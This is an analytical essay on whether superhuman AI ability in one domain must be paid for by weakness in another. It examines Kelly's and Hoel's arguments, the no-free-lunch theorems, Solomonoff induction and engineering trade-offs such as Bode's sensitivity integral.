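# The no-free-lunch argument about AI: does superhuman ability in one domain require weakness in another?

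## The argument and the claims it contains

The no-free-lunch argument about artificial intelligence is that an AI system which surpasses humans in one domain must be weak in another. Its proponents reason that engineering and evolution both involve trade-offs, where getting more of one quality means giving up some of another, so designing minds should involve them too. The name comes from the no-free-lunch (NFL) theorems of machine learning and optimisation, according to which all learning or search methods have the same average performance across all possible problems, weighted equally.

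Writers mostly aim the argument at superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, 2026). If strength in one domain requires weakness in another, nobody will ever build such an intellect.

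### Kelly's maxim and Hoel's principle

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired magazine, presented a popular version of the argument in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his blog The Technium. He wrote that AI systems will follow the same "engineering maxim" as everything else made or born: "You cannot optimize every dimension. You can only have tradeoffs." He argued that a general-purpose mind would do many things passably, but specialised agents would beat it at each.

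Kelly supports the argument with examples from animals and machines. A squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but its other mental abilities are much weaker than ours. A calculator beats everyone at arithmetic. Two centuries after the industrial revolution, machines as a class are faster and stronger than people, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. Kelly expects that AI systems will likewise exceed humans in many dimensions, "but no one entity will do all we do better".

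The comparison with industrial machines gives little evidence about what engineers could build, because it covers only what they have built, in a period when few of them had any reason to want one machine that runs, lifts and cuts. Kelly acknowledged that he could be wrong and that the probability of some kind of AI singularity is above zero. His view has since shifted slightly. In *Three Modes of Cognition*, a Technium post of March 2026, he still treats intelligence as a compound of more primitive elements, but he credits large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) with "a type of super-smartness" in one of those elements, reasoning from knowledge.

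The neuroscientist Erik Hoel took the idea further in an essay first published in July 2017 and later updated on his blog, The Intrinsic Perspective. Hoel thinks Kelly's objections all come from one disagreement about what intelligence is. Believers in superintelligence treat it as a single variable, with rocks at one end and a godlike AI at the other. Hoel prefers an evolutionary picture, in which an intelligence adapts to a small part of the space of possible problems, as a species adapts to a niche. He cites the NFL theorems but doesn't rest his case on them, because they apply to all possibilities regardless of how likely each one is. He wants a broader "No Free Lunch principle" that covers evolution, learning and engineering.

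Hoel's main argument for the principle is an analogy with a "superorganism" that is fitter in every environment than the fittest creature now living there. It would have to tolerate more heat than the bacteria of deep-sea vents, survive harsher conditions than a tardigrade, multiply faster than bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Hoel says such an organism can be defined but not constructed. He thinks the same of a mind that plays perfect Go, picks two matching pixels out of television noise, tells a funny story, bluffs at poker, factors immense numbers and plans world domination.

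As evidence from AI, Hoel cited the notorious difficulty of getting a network trained on one task to do well at another. He also described a talk by Julian Togelius, who designs AI programs that play computer games, in which a figure showed that no program did well across the full selection of games. When he updated the essay, he acknowledged that some of this evidence was outdated because single agents can now do very well at several tasks without switching between modules. He now expects human-equivalent general AI within his lifetime, though he still thinks "true superintelligence" is impossible.

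That concession weakens his argument more than he admits. A principle that allows a machine as general as a person, but rules out one that is better in every domain, must set a limit somewhere between the two, and the superorganism analogy gives no way to locate it.

### Three claims of different strength

"No free lunch" can mean several things, and distinguishing them requires some definitions. A *task* is one kind of problem with some way of scoring the result, such as winning a chess game. A *domain* is a family of related tasks, such as board games or medicine. *Performance* is the score a system gets within given limits of time and resources. A system is *superhuman* at a task if it outperforms the best people at it (Kelly sometimes uses a lower bar, the average person). A *generalist* is a system for many kinds of task, and a *specialist* is a system for one.

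A *trade-off* is a relation between two abilities in which raising one lowers the other when everything else is held fixed. A phone with a brighter screen runs for fewer hours on the same battery, but a phone with a bigger battery can have a brighter screen and run for longer.

With these terms, the literature contains three different claims.

- The *weak claim*: no system is the best possible at every task.
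- The *middle claim*: any gain at one task is paid for by a loss at some other task.
- The *strong claim*: a system above human level in one domain must be below human level in some other domain that matters.

The weak claim does not imply the strong one. Suppose a single program ranks second in the world at chess, translation and predicting the shapes of proteins, each time behind a specialist program and ahead of every human. The weak claim holds for this program because it is not the best at any of the three tasks, even though it is superhuman at all of them.

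The middle claim also fails to show that superhuman ability in one domain requires weakness in another. A program might score 90 on one task and 50 on another, where the best people score 20 on both. If its engineers retune it to score 95 and 45, it gets worse at the second task but remains far above human level there. A chess program that could not find its way to city hall fits the strong claim, but examples like this cannot prove that every superhuman system must have such a weakness. One system that beats people in every domain that matters would refute the claim.

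Hoel moves between these claims in his essay without saying so. The superorganism has to beat every record-holder at its own speciality, so its impossibility supports only the weak claim. Hoel makes the middle claim when he writes that adapting a network to perform in one way means "implicitly handicapping it in some other way". He is more cautious about biology, where he writes that a mutation that helps in one environment will "often, perhaps always" hurt in others. His conclusion about superintelligence needs something close to the strong claim. He adds that specialists will outcompete any generalist, and that this is already happening to people. Humans are the generalists in that example, so if anything it is a reason for humans to worry. A generalist AI that loses to specialist machines may still beat humans at everything.

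Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) defend trade-offs vigorously in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, but they stop well short of the strong claim. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, is among the co-authors. They argue that, with finite energy, an approach that concentrates on a finite set of tasks will outperform one that spreads the same energy over infinitely many, since in the limit each of the infinitely many tasks gets almost nothing. They conclude that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry is unlikely to match a protein specialist at proteins. Yet the goal they set for the field is a system capable of "adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do". Their proposal allows for a weakness at any given moment, because the system need not master the whole human range at once, but it does not allow for a domain in which people stay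 permanently ahead.

Their opponents also accept the weak claim. In December 2025 LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that he was confusing general with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's report, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepted that any practical, finite system must specialise to some degree around whatever it is learning, but argued that such a system can still, in principle, learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people never have enough of these and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both sides can be right, because neither position limits machines to human-level ability.

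### The premises of the strong claim

The following argument for the strong claim is reconstructed from what Kelly and Hoel say, since neither sets it out step by step.

1. A system's abilities draw on something limited, such as energy, time or memory.
2. So a gain in one ability is a loss in another.
3. Humans and AI systems face the same limit, and humans are already at it or near it.

Therefore a system that is superhuman in one domain must be subhuman in another.

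A simple calculation shows how much the argument depends on the third premise. Suppose two abilities share one budget. A person's scores, *h*₁ and *h*₂, add up to the whole human budget, *H*. A machine's scores, *m*₁ and *m*₂, add up to at most *M*. If the budgets are equal (*M* = *H*) and the machine beats the person at the first task (*m*₁ > *h*₁), then the machine's second score is at most *H* − *m*₁, which is less than *H* − *h*₁ = *h*₂. The machine therefore loses at the second task, and the strong claim follows.

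Now suppose the machine has a larger budget, with *H* = 100 and *M* = 300. If each budget is split evenly, the person scores 50 on both tasks and the machine scores 150 on both. The machine still faces a trade-off, since it must give up a point on one task to gain a point on the other, and it cannot score 300 on both. The weak claim and premises 1 and 2 therefore hold, but the strong claim is false.

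Kelly comes closest to stating premise 3 when he asks, of the limit of intelligence, "Why can't we be at the maximum?", and suggests that if we aren't, the limit may be only a short distance away. He expects a limit because every known physical quantity is finite, but a finite limit can be very distant. A reader commenting beneath the essay on The Intrinsic Perspective makes this point using speed. No machine can exceed the speed of light, but machines can stay below it and still be very fast on human scales. Similarly, people could be far from the point at which abilities start to trade off against each other.

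Chess seems to be evidence against premise 3. Goldfeder and colleagues observe that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player ever, is no match for the best programs, and that a program much stronger than Carlsen is no longer particularly hard to write. A defender of the premise can fairly reply that humans were under no selection pressure to play chess well, so we would expect them to score low on it even if their total budget were near its limit. Because the premise is about that total, testing it requires evidence on many abilities at once.

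Premise 2 is also questionable, because it follows from premise 1 only if the tasks compete for the limited resource. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training a model on several tasks together can improve it when the tasks share an underlying structure, while training it on conflicting tasks makes it worse at them. They also say that the generalist in their protein example will fall behind "unless it internally recovers specialization", for instance by routing each query to a dedicated part of itself.

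This raises the question of what counts as one system. Kelly's claim is about "no one entity", and Hoel's is about no single "integrated" system. A machine that contains one specialist in protein folding and another in folding laundry, and hands each job to the right one, might not count as integrated, but it would still do both jobs better than people do. The commenter on Hoel's essay adds that software is flexible in a way bodies are not, so an AI could reshape itself for each task and change back afterwards.

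Even if all three premises hold, they don't establish the strong claim that the weakness must be in something that matters. They imply only a weakness somewhere among the tasks that share the budget, and it may be in an ability nobody minds losing. The same commenter gives the example of an AI that gives up throwing stones accurately at mammoths in exchange for better stock-market prediction.

### A second route to a similar conclusion

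Some writers expect superhuman and subhuman abilities to occur together because the same mechanism produces both. This *common-cause claim* does not depend on budgets. It holds that one cannot remove a system's weaknesses without also removing its strengths.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss evidence that could support this view, which comes from image classifiers, programs that label the objects in pictures. A tiny change to an image, invisible to people, can make a classifier mislabel it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Ilyas and colleagues which indicate that the classifier is responding consistently to features of the image that human eyes miss. On this reading, the same unfamiliar process produces both the odd errors and the many correct labels. The common-cause claim is that the two are also inseparable, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel do not say.

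The two routes call for different tests. If a shared budget causes the weakness, a bigger budget should reduce it. But if the mechanism causes it, more of the same mechanism may not remove it, while a different mechanism might.

### Whether "smarter than humans" means anything

Kelly also objects that intelligence "is not a single dimension", and so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept, which would make the whole question pointless. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, and he sees no reason to expect a single scale for machines. Togelius, the researcher whose games Hoel used as evidence, agrees at least that intelligence has more than one dimension. In *Complementary Intelligence*, Togelius (2026) calls talk of a one-dimensional intelligence "actively harmful" for understanding either humans or machines.

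The standard reply treats the two halves separately. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, leaves open whether intelligence has many dimensions but denies that the second half follows. Its example is playing center field in baseball, which takes several distinct skills, including running, throwing and hitting with power. Every major-league center fielder is still far better at the position than the post's author, because each is better at every component skill. The post adds that a superintelligence need not resemble a human mind or be unlimited, since "it only needs to outperform us".

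This reply also holds against the most careful recent argument that intelligence has many dimensions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any overall intelligence score is arbitrary, because it requires listing all the types of task and giving each a weight, and another list with other weights would be just as plausible. That is a good objection to ranking two systems when each is better at something, but it does not apply when one system is better at everything on the list, because that system scores higher under any positive weights.

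The list itself is harder to agree on. One commenter on the Princeton post asked whether anyone knows the components of intelligence as well as scouts know those of center field. If the list is long enough, no system will ever be ahead on every item. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that people cannot detect electric fields in water or dodge softballs while hovering in place, and a longer list would likewise include abilities that machines lack. They expect humans to keep some advantages for as long as human and machine architectures differ, but they consider this likely, not necessary as the strong claim requires.

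An AI may also not need to surpass humans on every dimension to gain power over them. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answers Kelly by name. He accepts that a machine could exceed people in all the relevant dimensions but says that the case against Kelly does not depend on it. He points out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's standard, then, humans are not smarter than chimpanzees, but Russell calls this "cold comfort" to the chimpanzees, who despite their better memory survive only because humans allow it.

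Kelly addresses outcomes under another heading, where he argues that thinking is only one factor in progress, since experiments on living cells take months or years however clever the experimenter is. That may well slow a superhuman system down, but it slows human experimenters too, and it gives no reason to think that people would stay ahead in the abilities that decide a contest. An AI system that is worse than people at some things offers them protection only if those things include an ability that would decide such a contest.

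## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

David Wolpert published the first no-free-lunch theorem, for supervised learning, in 1996, and he and William Macready published one for search in 1997. In both, all methods perform equally well on average because the average gives every possible problem the same weight, however unlikely the problem is.

### An example with eight functions

In supervised learning, a program receives some inputs with their correct outputs and must predict the outputs for other inputs. Suppose there are only three inputs, each with an output of 0 or 1. Then there are 2³ = 8 possible functions from inputs to outputs. A string of three digits describes each function, so 011 is the function with output 0 for the first input and 1 for the other two. The program sees the first two digits and predicts the third.

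The table shows how three simple rules do. A function is non-decreasing if its digits never fall from 1 to 0.

| Function | Repeat the last value | Predict its opposite | Always predict 0 | Non-decreasing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | right | wrong | right | yes |
| 001 | wrong | right | wrong | yes |
| 010 | wrong | right | right | no |
| 011 | right | wrong | wrong | yes |
| 100 | right | wrong | right | no |
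| 101 | wrong | right | wrong | no |
| 110 | wrong | right | right | no |
| 111 | right | wrong | wrong | yes |

Every rule is right on 4 of the 8 functions, because the functions come in four pairs, such as 010 and 011, that share their first two digits and differ in the third. The learner cannot tell the members of a pair apart, so it makes the same prediction for both and is right about exactly one.

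Now suppose that only the four non-decreasing functions can occur. "Repeat" is right on 3 of them and "opposite" on 1. The rules are the same as before, so this difference comes from limiting which functions can occur.

The rules differ in their *inductive bias*, the assumptions that lead a learner to prefer some generalisations over others that fit its data equally well. If the first two digits are 0 and 1, the functions 010 and 011 both fit the data perfectly. "Repeat" favours 011, and whether that is a good choice depends on which functions occur in the world.

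Wolpert's *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) gives the general form of this dependence. A method's expected performance is a sum over all functions, Σ *P*(*f*) × score(*f*), where *P*(*f*) is the probability of meeting the function *f* and the method alone determines its score on each function. If each non-decreasing function has probability 1/4, "repeat" gets 1/4 × (1 + 0 + 1 + 1) = 3/4. If all eight functions have probability 1/8, every rule gets 1/2.

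### The two theorems and their conditions

The theorem for supervised learning extends this tie to any number of inputs and outputs. When the outputs are 0 and 1, every learning method has an expected error of exactly 1/2, the same as guessing with a coin. The theorem needs several conditions:

- The sets of possible inputs and outputs are finite.
- The average gives every function from inputs to outputs the same weight.
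- The score counts only inputs that were not among the learner's examples. Otherwise a program that memorised its examples would beat one that forgot them.
- The scoring rule treats errors evenly enough. Counting 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one will do, but some other scoring rules break the tie.
- The learner is a fixed procedure that turns data into predictions.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the tie with someone who guesses each morning whether breakfast will be tasty, based on the previous mornings. Over three mornings there are eight possible histories and 128 possible guessing rules. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three and three mistakes in one. So all the rules have the same distribution of mistakes, and therefore the same average.

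Wolpert's favourite illustration concerns cross-validation, a routine way to choose between learning methods. A researcher holds back part of the data, trains each method on the rest and keeps the method that best predicts the held-back part. Wolpert imagines a second researcher who keeps the method that predicts it worst. Averaged over all functions, the second researcher does as well as the first. Wolpert finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer the second approach, but he argues that the usual preference for the first rests on an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to formalise.

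The theorem for search concerns a different task, which is to find an input with a good output, such as a short delivery route. A search algorithm tries one point, learns its value and uses the results so far to pick the next point. Again there are finitely many points and values, and every function has equal weight. The algorithm has no access to the function except through the values it collects, and only distinct evaluations count, since a program could otherwise waste its time on points it had already tried. Let *m* be the number of distinct points tried and Φ any measure of how good the resulting list of values is. The theorem states that

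Σ E(Φ | *f*, *m*, *A*), summed over all functions *f*,

is the same for every algorithm *A*.

McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, repeats an intuitive explanation from Joseph Culberson. Choosing a function at random from all possible functions is equivalent to choosing each of its values at random when the algorithm first evaluates that point. The values already seen then carry no information about the next one, so the algorithm can't use them to improve its search.

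The eight functions also illustrate this. Suppose the aim is to find a 1 in as few tries as possible, and compare searching from left to right with searching from right to left. Over all eight functions, each search finds a 1 on the first try in four cases, on the second in two and on the third in one, and fails on 000. But on the non-decreasing functions that contain a 1 (001, 011 and 111), the search from the right always succeeds on the first try, while the search from the left needs three, two and one tries respectively.

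### Which sets of problems produce a tie

The original search theorem averages over all functions, but search algorithms can also tie on a smaller set. In 2001 Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved that all search algorithms tie on a set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is *closed under permutation*, meaning that shuffling any member's values among the inputs always gives a function in the set.

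The set {001, 010, 100} is closed, because shuffling the digits of any member always gives a member of the set. The set of non-decreasing functions is not closed, because shuffling 001 gives 010, which decreases at the last step. This lack of closure allows the search from the right to do better.

In *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, Igel and Toussaint give a formula for the number of closed sets. If a closed set contains a function, it must also contain every function that has the same values the same number of times. This sorts the functions in the example into four blocks: 000 by itself, the three functions with a single 1, the three with two 1s, and 111 by itself. A closed set is any combination of whole blocks, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 non-empty closed sets, out of 2⁸ − 1 = 255 non-empty sets of functions. With four inputs instead of three, 31 of the 65,535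 non-empty sets are closed, and the fraction keeps shrinking as the number of inputs grows.

These closed sets are the ones on which searches tie, but prediction rules may still differ on them. On the closed set that contains only 000, "repeat" is always right and "opposite" is always wrong. For prediction rules to tie in the example, a set that contains one member of a pair such as 010 and 011 must also contain the other. There are also 15 sets of this kind, but most of them are not closed.

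The rarity of closed sets is weak evidence that one method can be better than another on the problems people really face. McDermott objects that the problems of science and industry are not a random draw from all possible sets of functions. Any particular set would be extremely improbable in such a draw, including the one people really face, so the low fraction of closed sets doesn't show that the real set isn't closed.

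The structure of real problems gives a better reason. Igel and Toussaint point out that inputs usually have neighbours, and that outputs rarely jump from one extreme to the other between them. A slightly longer wing, for example, changes an aeroplane's drag slightly. Shuffling the values would put the extremes next to each other, so a set of functions without such jumps cannot be closed. Their later paper, *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, extended the result to functions that are not equally likely. The tie then requires any two functions within a block to have the same probability. In the example, 001 would have to be exactly as probable as 010.

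### From the theorems to the strong claim

Over the set of all functions, the search theorem supports the middle claim, that any gain comes with a loss elsewhere. If one search algorithm does better than another on some functions, it must do worse by the same total amount on the rest. The learning theorem implies the same trade-off in the example, where "repeat" gets 3 of 4 on the non-decreasing functions and 1 of 4 on the others.

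The strong claim needs more, since it says that the loss falls in a domain that matters. Let "always predict 0" stand for a human and "repeat" for a machine, in a world that produces only non-decreasing functions. The human is right only on 000, while the machine is right on 000, 011 and 111, so the human never beats the machine in this world. The human's compensating wins come on 010 and 110, which never occur there. Both rules are still right on 4 of the 8 possible functions, as the theorem requires.

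Real problems could have the same pattern on a much larger scale. McDermott informally divides functions into three kinds. Some have structure that guides a search towards good points, some have structure that misleads it, and by far the largest group has no usable structure. A single algorithm could beat random search in every field of application and lose only on functions that nobody wants to optimise. He doubts that any existing algorithm does this, but the theorems do not rule it out. In his view, general-purpose algorithms are already specialised, because decades of trial and error have fitted them to the kinds of problem people care about.

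He also identifies a common mistake about the word "domain". The search theorem compares functions on one fixed set of points. If an algorithm is good at planning routes, the theorem guarantees that it is bad at some other functions on the same set of routes. The theorem doesn't show how well the algorithm will fit equations to data, because equations are a different set of points. The strong claim is about domains like chess and medicine, so a loss of the kind the theorem describes would not count as a loss in another domain. One could define a single space containing both routes and equations, but as McDermott notes, the algorithm does not run on that space.

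If a person's way of learning counts as a fixed procedure, the theorem applies to people too, and guessing by coin flip does as well as the person on average. The coin's wins over the person add up to as much as its losses, but this doesn't show that coin flipping is a useful skill. The same sort of "weakness" in a superhuman machine would therefore not help the people competing with it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald suggest that everyday human reasoning may involve informal elements that put it outside the theorem. A defender of the strong claim can take that view, but then the theorem no longer compares machines with people.

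Sterkenburg and Grünwald prefer a weaker result that drops the equal weighting. For any learner that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another such learner does well. This is the weak claim applied to learning, and it does not imply the middle claim. They also report proofs by the philosopher Gordon Belot about computable learners that predict endless sequences of 0s and 1s. On several definitions of success, every learner has a rival that succeeds in all the same cases and in others too. There is therefore no best learner, even though replacing a learner with this rival would add successes without losing any.

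### Where a bias could get its justification

A defender of the argument can accept all of this and still ask why anyone would choose "repeat". The rule does better than others because only non-decreasing functions occur, but no one could learn that from two digits, so whoever chose the bias needs a reason for it.

*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) generalises this worry. It agrees with readers who say the theorems no longer apply under reasonable assumptions about the problems, but argues that their lesson still holds, because any procedure for choosing a method is itself a method that somebody had to choose. David Hume raised the underlying problem in the eighteenth century. People expect the future to resemble the past, but they cannot derive that expectation from experience without already assuming it.

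Real data lead to the same problem. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the example of a function from 19 inputs to 19 outputs with three known values: 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11. Most people would guess that every number goes to itself, so 0 goes to 0. But the remainder of *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11) after division by 19 fits the three values equally well and sends 0 to 9. About 288 quintillion functions (19¹⁶) fit the three values, and equal numbers of them send 0 to each of the 19 possible outputs.

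According to standard learning theory, we should choose a small family of functions, so that a good fit is unlikely to be luck. This doesn't settle which function to choose either, because the obvious guess belongs to the family of straight lines, which has 361 members here, and the odd one belongs to another family of the same size. The second family seems contrived because it was designed using the odd function, but without a prior preference for straight lines, there is no formal reason to favor either family.

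Ebtekar and colleagues use what they call the meta-no-free-lunch corollary to answer the objection that straight lines have served people well before. The proof needs only one new step, which is to treat a series of problems as a single large function. Its input is the number of the problem, and its output is the whole function that solves that problem. Predicting the next problem's solution is then an ordinary learning task, so the original counting argument applies.

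In the eight-function case, suppose a learner has seen nine problems, all of them non-decreasing functions. The tenth could still be any of the eight functions. Only four of those are non-decreasing, the same number as before the learner had seen any problems.

Evolution does not avoid this problem either, because selection can build on an existing bias but cannot create one. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with one of the functions on 19 inputs. Each day the creatures receive one input, and only those that answer with the same number survive. If the first three inputs are 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors are right about those numbers. But if the original population contained every function in equal proportion, only 1 in 19 of them will survive a new input on the fourth day.

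I think this is the most serious use of the theorems, but it concerns whether a learner's bias can be justified, while the strong claim concerns ability. A learner whose bias happens to suit the world will predict well whether or not anyone can justify that bias. Human biases lack the same justification. The corollary would support the strong claim only if it showed that human biases suit some domain that no machine's bias could suit, but it doesn't distinguish between humans and machines.

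Wolpert tries to put the burden of proof on those who trust a particular method. He argues that they cannot simply point out that the real world is not uniform, because as many possible probability distributions over problems favour one algorithm as favour its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this gives equal weight to every *distribution*, which needs justification as much as giving equal weight to every function did. They quote R. Bharat Rao and colleagues, who described the original average, in which no learning method stands out, as assuming "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible".

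Sterkenburg and Grünwald offer a more modest justification. Many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model, which is a set of hypotheses that the user proposes. Learning theory can show that a method does about as well as possible relative to that model. This is enough reason to prefer ordinary cross-validation to anti-cross-validation, and it doesn't require a guarantee that the universe is suited to learning in general. The user still has to supply a sensible model, which is harder when a single system must deal with almost any question.

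### Solomonoff induction

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prediction method that does not require a separate model for each case. Its hypotheses are all possible computer programs, each of which predicts a sequence of data. A program *n* bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. As data arrive, programs that predicted them well gain weight relative to the others, and the method averages the programs' predictions according to these weights.

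The mixture's total loss has a bound that holds for every sequence. A predictor's loss on each term is log₂(1/*p*) bits, where *p* is the probability it gave to what then happened. If a program has starting weight *w*, the mixture gives every sequence at least *w* times the probability that the program gives it, so the mixture's total loss exceeds the program's by at most log₂(1/*w*) bits. For a program 100 bits long, that is at most 100 bits over the entire sequence, however long the sequence is.

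The mixture matters for the argument about trade-offs because it is a generalist that never falls far behind any specialist with a short program. The no-free-lunch theorems still hold. Most long sequences have no description much shorter than themselves, and the mixture does no better than chance on those. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) defend the mixture because it assumes only that the environment has *some* structure, without specifying which.

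How short a program is, however, depends on the programming language. A function that takes one line in one language may take pages in another, and a suitably chosen language can make any preference look like a preference for simplicity. Ebtekar and colleagues accept this and replace simplicity with accessibility. They give every program access to all the information the learner already has, which they call the learner's *information vantage point*. A program that needs the text of *Hamlet* would be long if it had to contain the play, but it can be very short if the learner already has a copy.

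Their main theorem limits how much any rival can gain. Write *q* for the vantage point, *p* for the rival's program and *x* for the data. Then, up to a fixed constant,

(charge to Solomonoff induction) − (charge to the rival) ≤ *I*(*p* : *x*, given *q*),

where the right-hand side measures how much the rival's program helps to describe the data beyond what *q* already provides. A rival can win by a wide margin only if it has, in effect, part of the answer built in. They also prove that no short program can create information of this kind from nothing.

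The result shows that no method within the learner's reach would have done much better, though as Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge, it does not guarantee accurate predictions. It is also consistent with their own corollary, since favouring accessible programs is still a starting bias. But if every alternative is either out of reach or not much better, the demand for a further reason is much weaker. Ebtekar and colleagues name Simon McGregor, Daniel Herrmann, Sven Neth and Sterkenburg among those who have challenged Solomonoff induction as a standard for learning.

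The exact mixture is also impossible to run, because it would require knowing which programs eventually finish, and Alan Turing proved that no program can determine this for every program. Every predictor that a computer can run, including any substitute for the mixture, has a rival, about as fast, that computes the predictor's forecast and confidently predicts the opposite. On a sequence where the rival is always right, the predictor falls behind without limit. Adding the rival to the mixture creates a new predictor, which has a rival of its own. The weak claim therefore holds for all real machines, and for people as well if brains do nothing that a computer could not.

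There is some evidence, which Ebtekar and colleagues regard as preliminary, that neural networks have a bias of roughly this kind. They cite a proof that, in wide networks, unusually many settings of the internal parameters compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. They also cite experiments in which Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the output of random programs to imitate Solomonoff induction. Ebtekar and colleagues' theorem also ignores computing time, which is a large omission for systems that have a limited amount of it. They leave the trade-off between time and data for others to analyse.

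### General and universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned similar ideas into a definition of intelligence in 2007. They defined it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they included every environment that a computer could simulate. Their measure, which they called *universal intelligence*, adds up an agent's expected success across all these environments and gives simpler ones more weight. Because the weights are unequal, one agent can be more intelligent than another overall. The measure has the same problems as Solomonoff induction, since the weights depend on a choice of language and nobody can compute them exactly.

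Goldfeder and colleagues reject it as a goal for AI, arguing that no system with finite resources could perform well across such a vast set of tasks. This is a fair objection to its use as a goal but a weaker one to its use as a measure, because a scale can rank two systems even if neither comes near the top.

The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis in December 2025 centred on the distinction between general and universal intelligence. LeCun argued that people seem general to themselves only because they cannot see what they are unable to do. The Decoder reports that he used chess as an example, saying people play it badly because they lack the memory and speed to search through enough sequences of moves. Hassabis answered that it is remarkable that people invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

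In the theorems' terms, Hassabis's examples suggest that a bias formed on one set of problems can suit problems far outside it, presumably because the problems share structure. They don't show that it suits every problem, and he didn't claim it does. His claim that a finite system could in principle learn anything computable rests on the idea that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, idealised computers that can run any program.

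His condition that the system has enough data matters, because a machine that can compute every function may still be unable to identify the right one from a few examples. A Turing machine therefore needs a suitable bias as much as any other learner, unless it has complete data on a finite domain. In that case nothing is left to predict, and the no-free-lunch theorem no longer applies. Ebtekar and colleagues make a related point about the theorems showing that neural networks can approximate any function. Even simple histograms can do this, so the property cannot explain why networks generalise well.

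Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, answered Hassabis in February 2026. They deny confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence would mean acting well in every computable environment, and general intelligence would mean being able to adapt to any computable task. They argue that humans have neither. They also doubt that brains are even approximately Turing machines, but their reply that people can handle only a tiny fraction of problems does not depend on that doubt.

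That fraction is tiny, but the count weights every function equally, as the theorems do. Nearly all the functions on a large domain are patternless lists of values, and people lose little by being unable to represent them. Every finite machine has the same limitation, so the count gives no reason to expect a machine to be weaker than people at anything they do.

Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the no-free-lunch theorem against definitions of general AI that cover every computable task, and then restate it as their argument from finite energy. These arguments are separate, because the theorem would hold even for a learner with unlimited energy, which would still have no information about outputs it has not seen. The argument from energy may be a good one, but it needs evidence that abilities compete for a limited resource.

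## When trade-offs bind in engineering and biology

Kelly's case rests on a maxim from engineering, and Hoel's on an analogy from biology. Trade-offs are common in both fields, but they have different causes, and what it would take to escape a trade-off depends on its cause.

Some trade-offs come from a *conservation law*, a mathematical result that fixes the total of some quantity, so that reducing it in one place increases it in another. More often they come from a *shared budget*. The energy a plant puts into making more seeds cannot also go into making bigger ones. Trade-offs can also come from *conflicting requirements*, when one feature of a design affects two qualities in opposite directions. A larger window lets in more light but loses more heat. Light and heat do not share a budget, so double glazing can make a room both bright and warm.

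More energy eases a trade-off that comes from a shared energy budget, and better parts can ease one that comes from conflicting requirements. A conservation law is harder to get around because it applies to every design that meets its conditions. It is therefore the closest thing in engineering to what Kelly and Hoel have in mind.

### Bode's conservation law

A feedback controller measures an error and acts to reduce it, as cruise control does when a car slows on a hill. Disturbances come at many frequencies, from long hills to quick gusts of wind, and the controller suppresses some better than others. Engineers describe its performance by the *sensitivity*, *S*(ω), which is the size of the error that a disturbance of frequency ω causes with the controller on, divided by its size with the controller off. A sensitivity of 0.5 means the controller halves the error, and a sensitivity of 2 means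 the controller doubles it.

Hendrik Bode showed that, for a system that is stable without a controller,

∫ ln |*S*(ω)| dω = 0, taken over all frequencies from zero to infinity.

The logarithm is negative where the controller reduces errors and positive where it amplifies them, so the reductions and amplifications must cancel. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) gives the usual name for this, the "waterbed effect", and sums it up as "there is no free lunch".

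Suppose a controller halves every disturbance with a frequency between 0 and 10 radians per second. That contributes 10 × ln 0.5 = −6.9 to the integral, so the controller must add 6.9 at other frequencies. If it spreads this evenly over the next 10 radians per second, it doubles the disturbances there, but over the next 100 it amplifies them by only 7%.

Stein (2003), a control engineer with long experience at Honeywell, warns that the penalty remains even when it is spread so thinly that it seems to disappear. He calls the conserved quantity "dirt" and compares the designer to someone digging a ditch, who can move dirt around but never get rid of it. Spreading the dirt in a thin layer over a wide range of frequencies requires the whole control loop to respond very precisely throughout that range, and physical hardware stops doing so above a certain frequency. Stein calls this limit the *available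 bandwidth*. It depends on the hardware, so no choice of control method can raise it.

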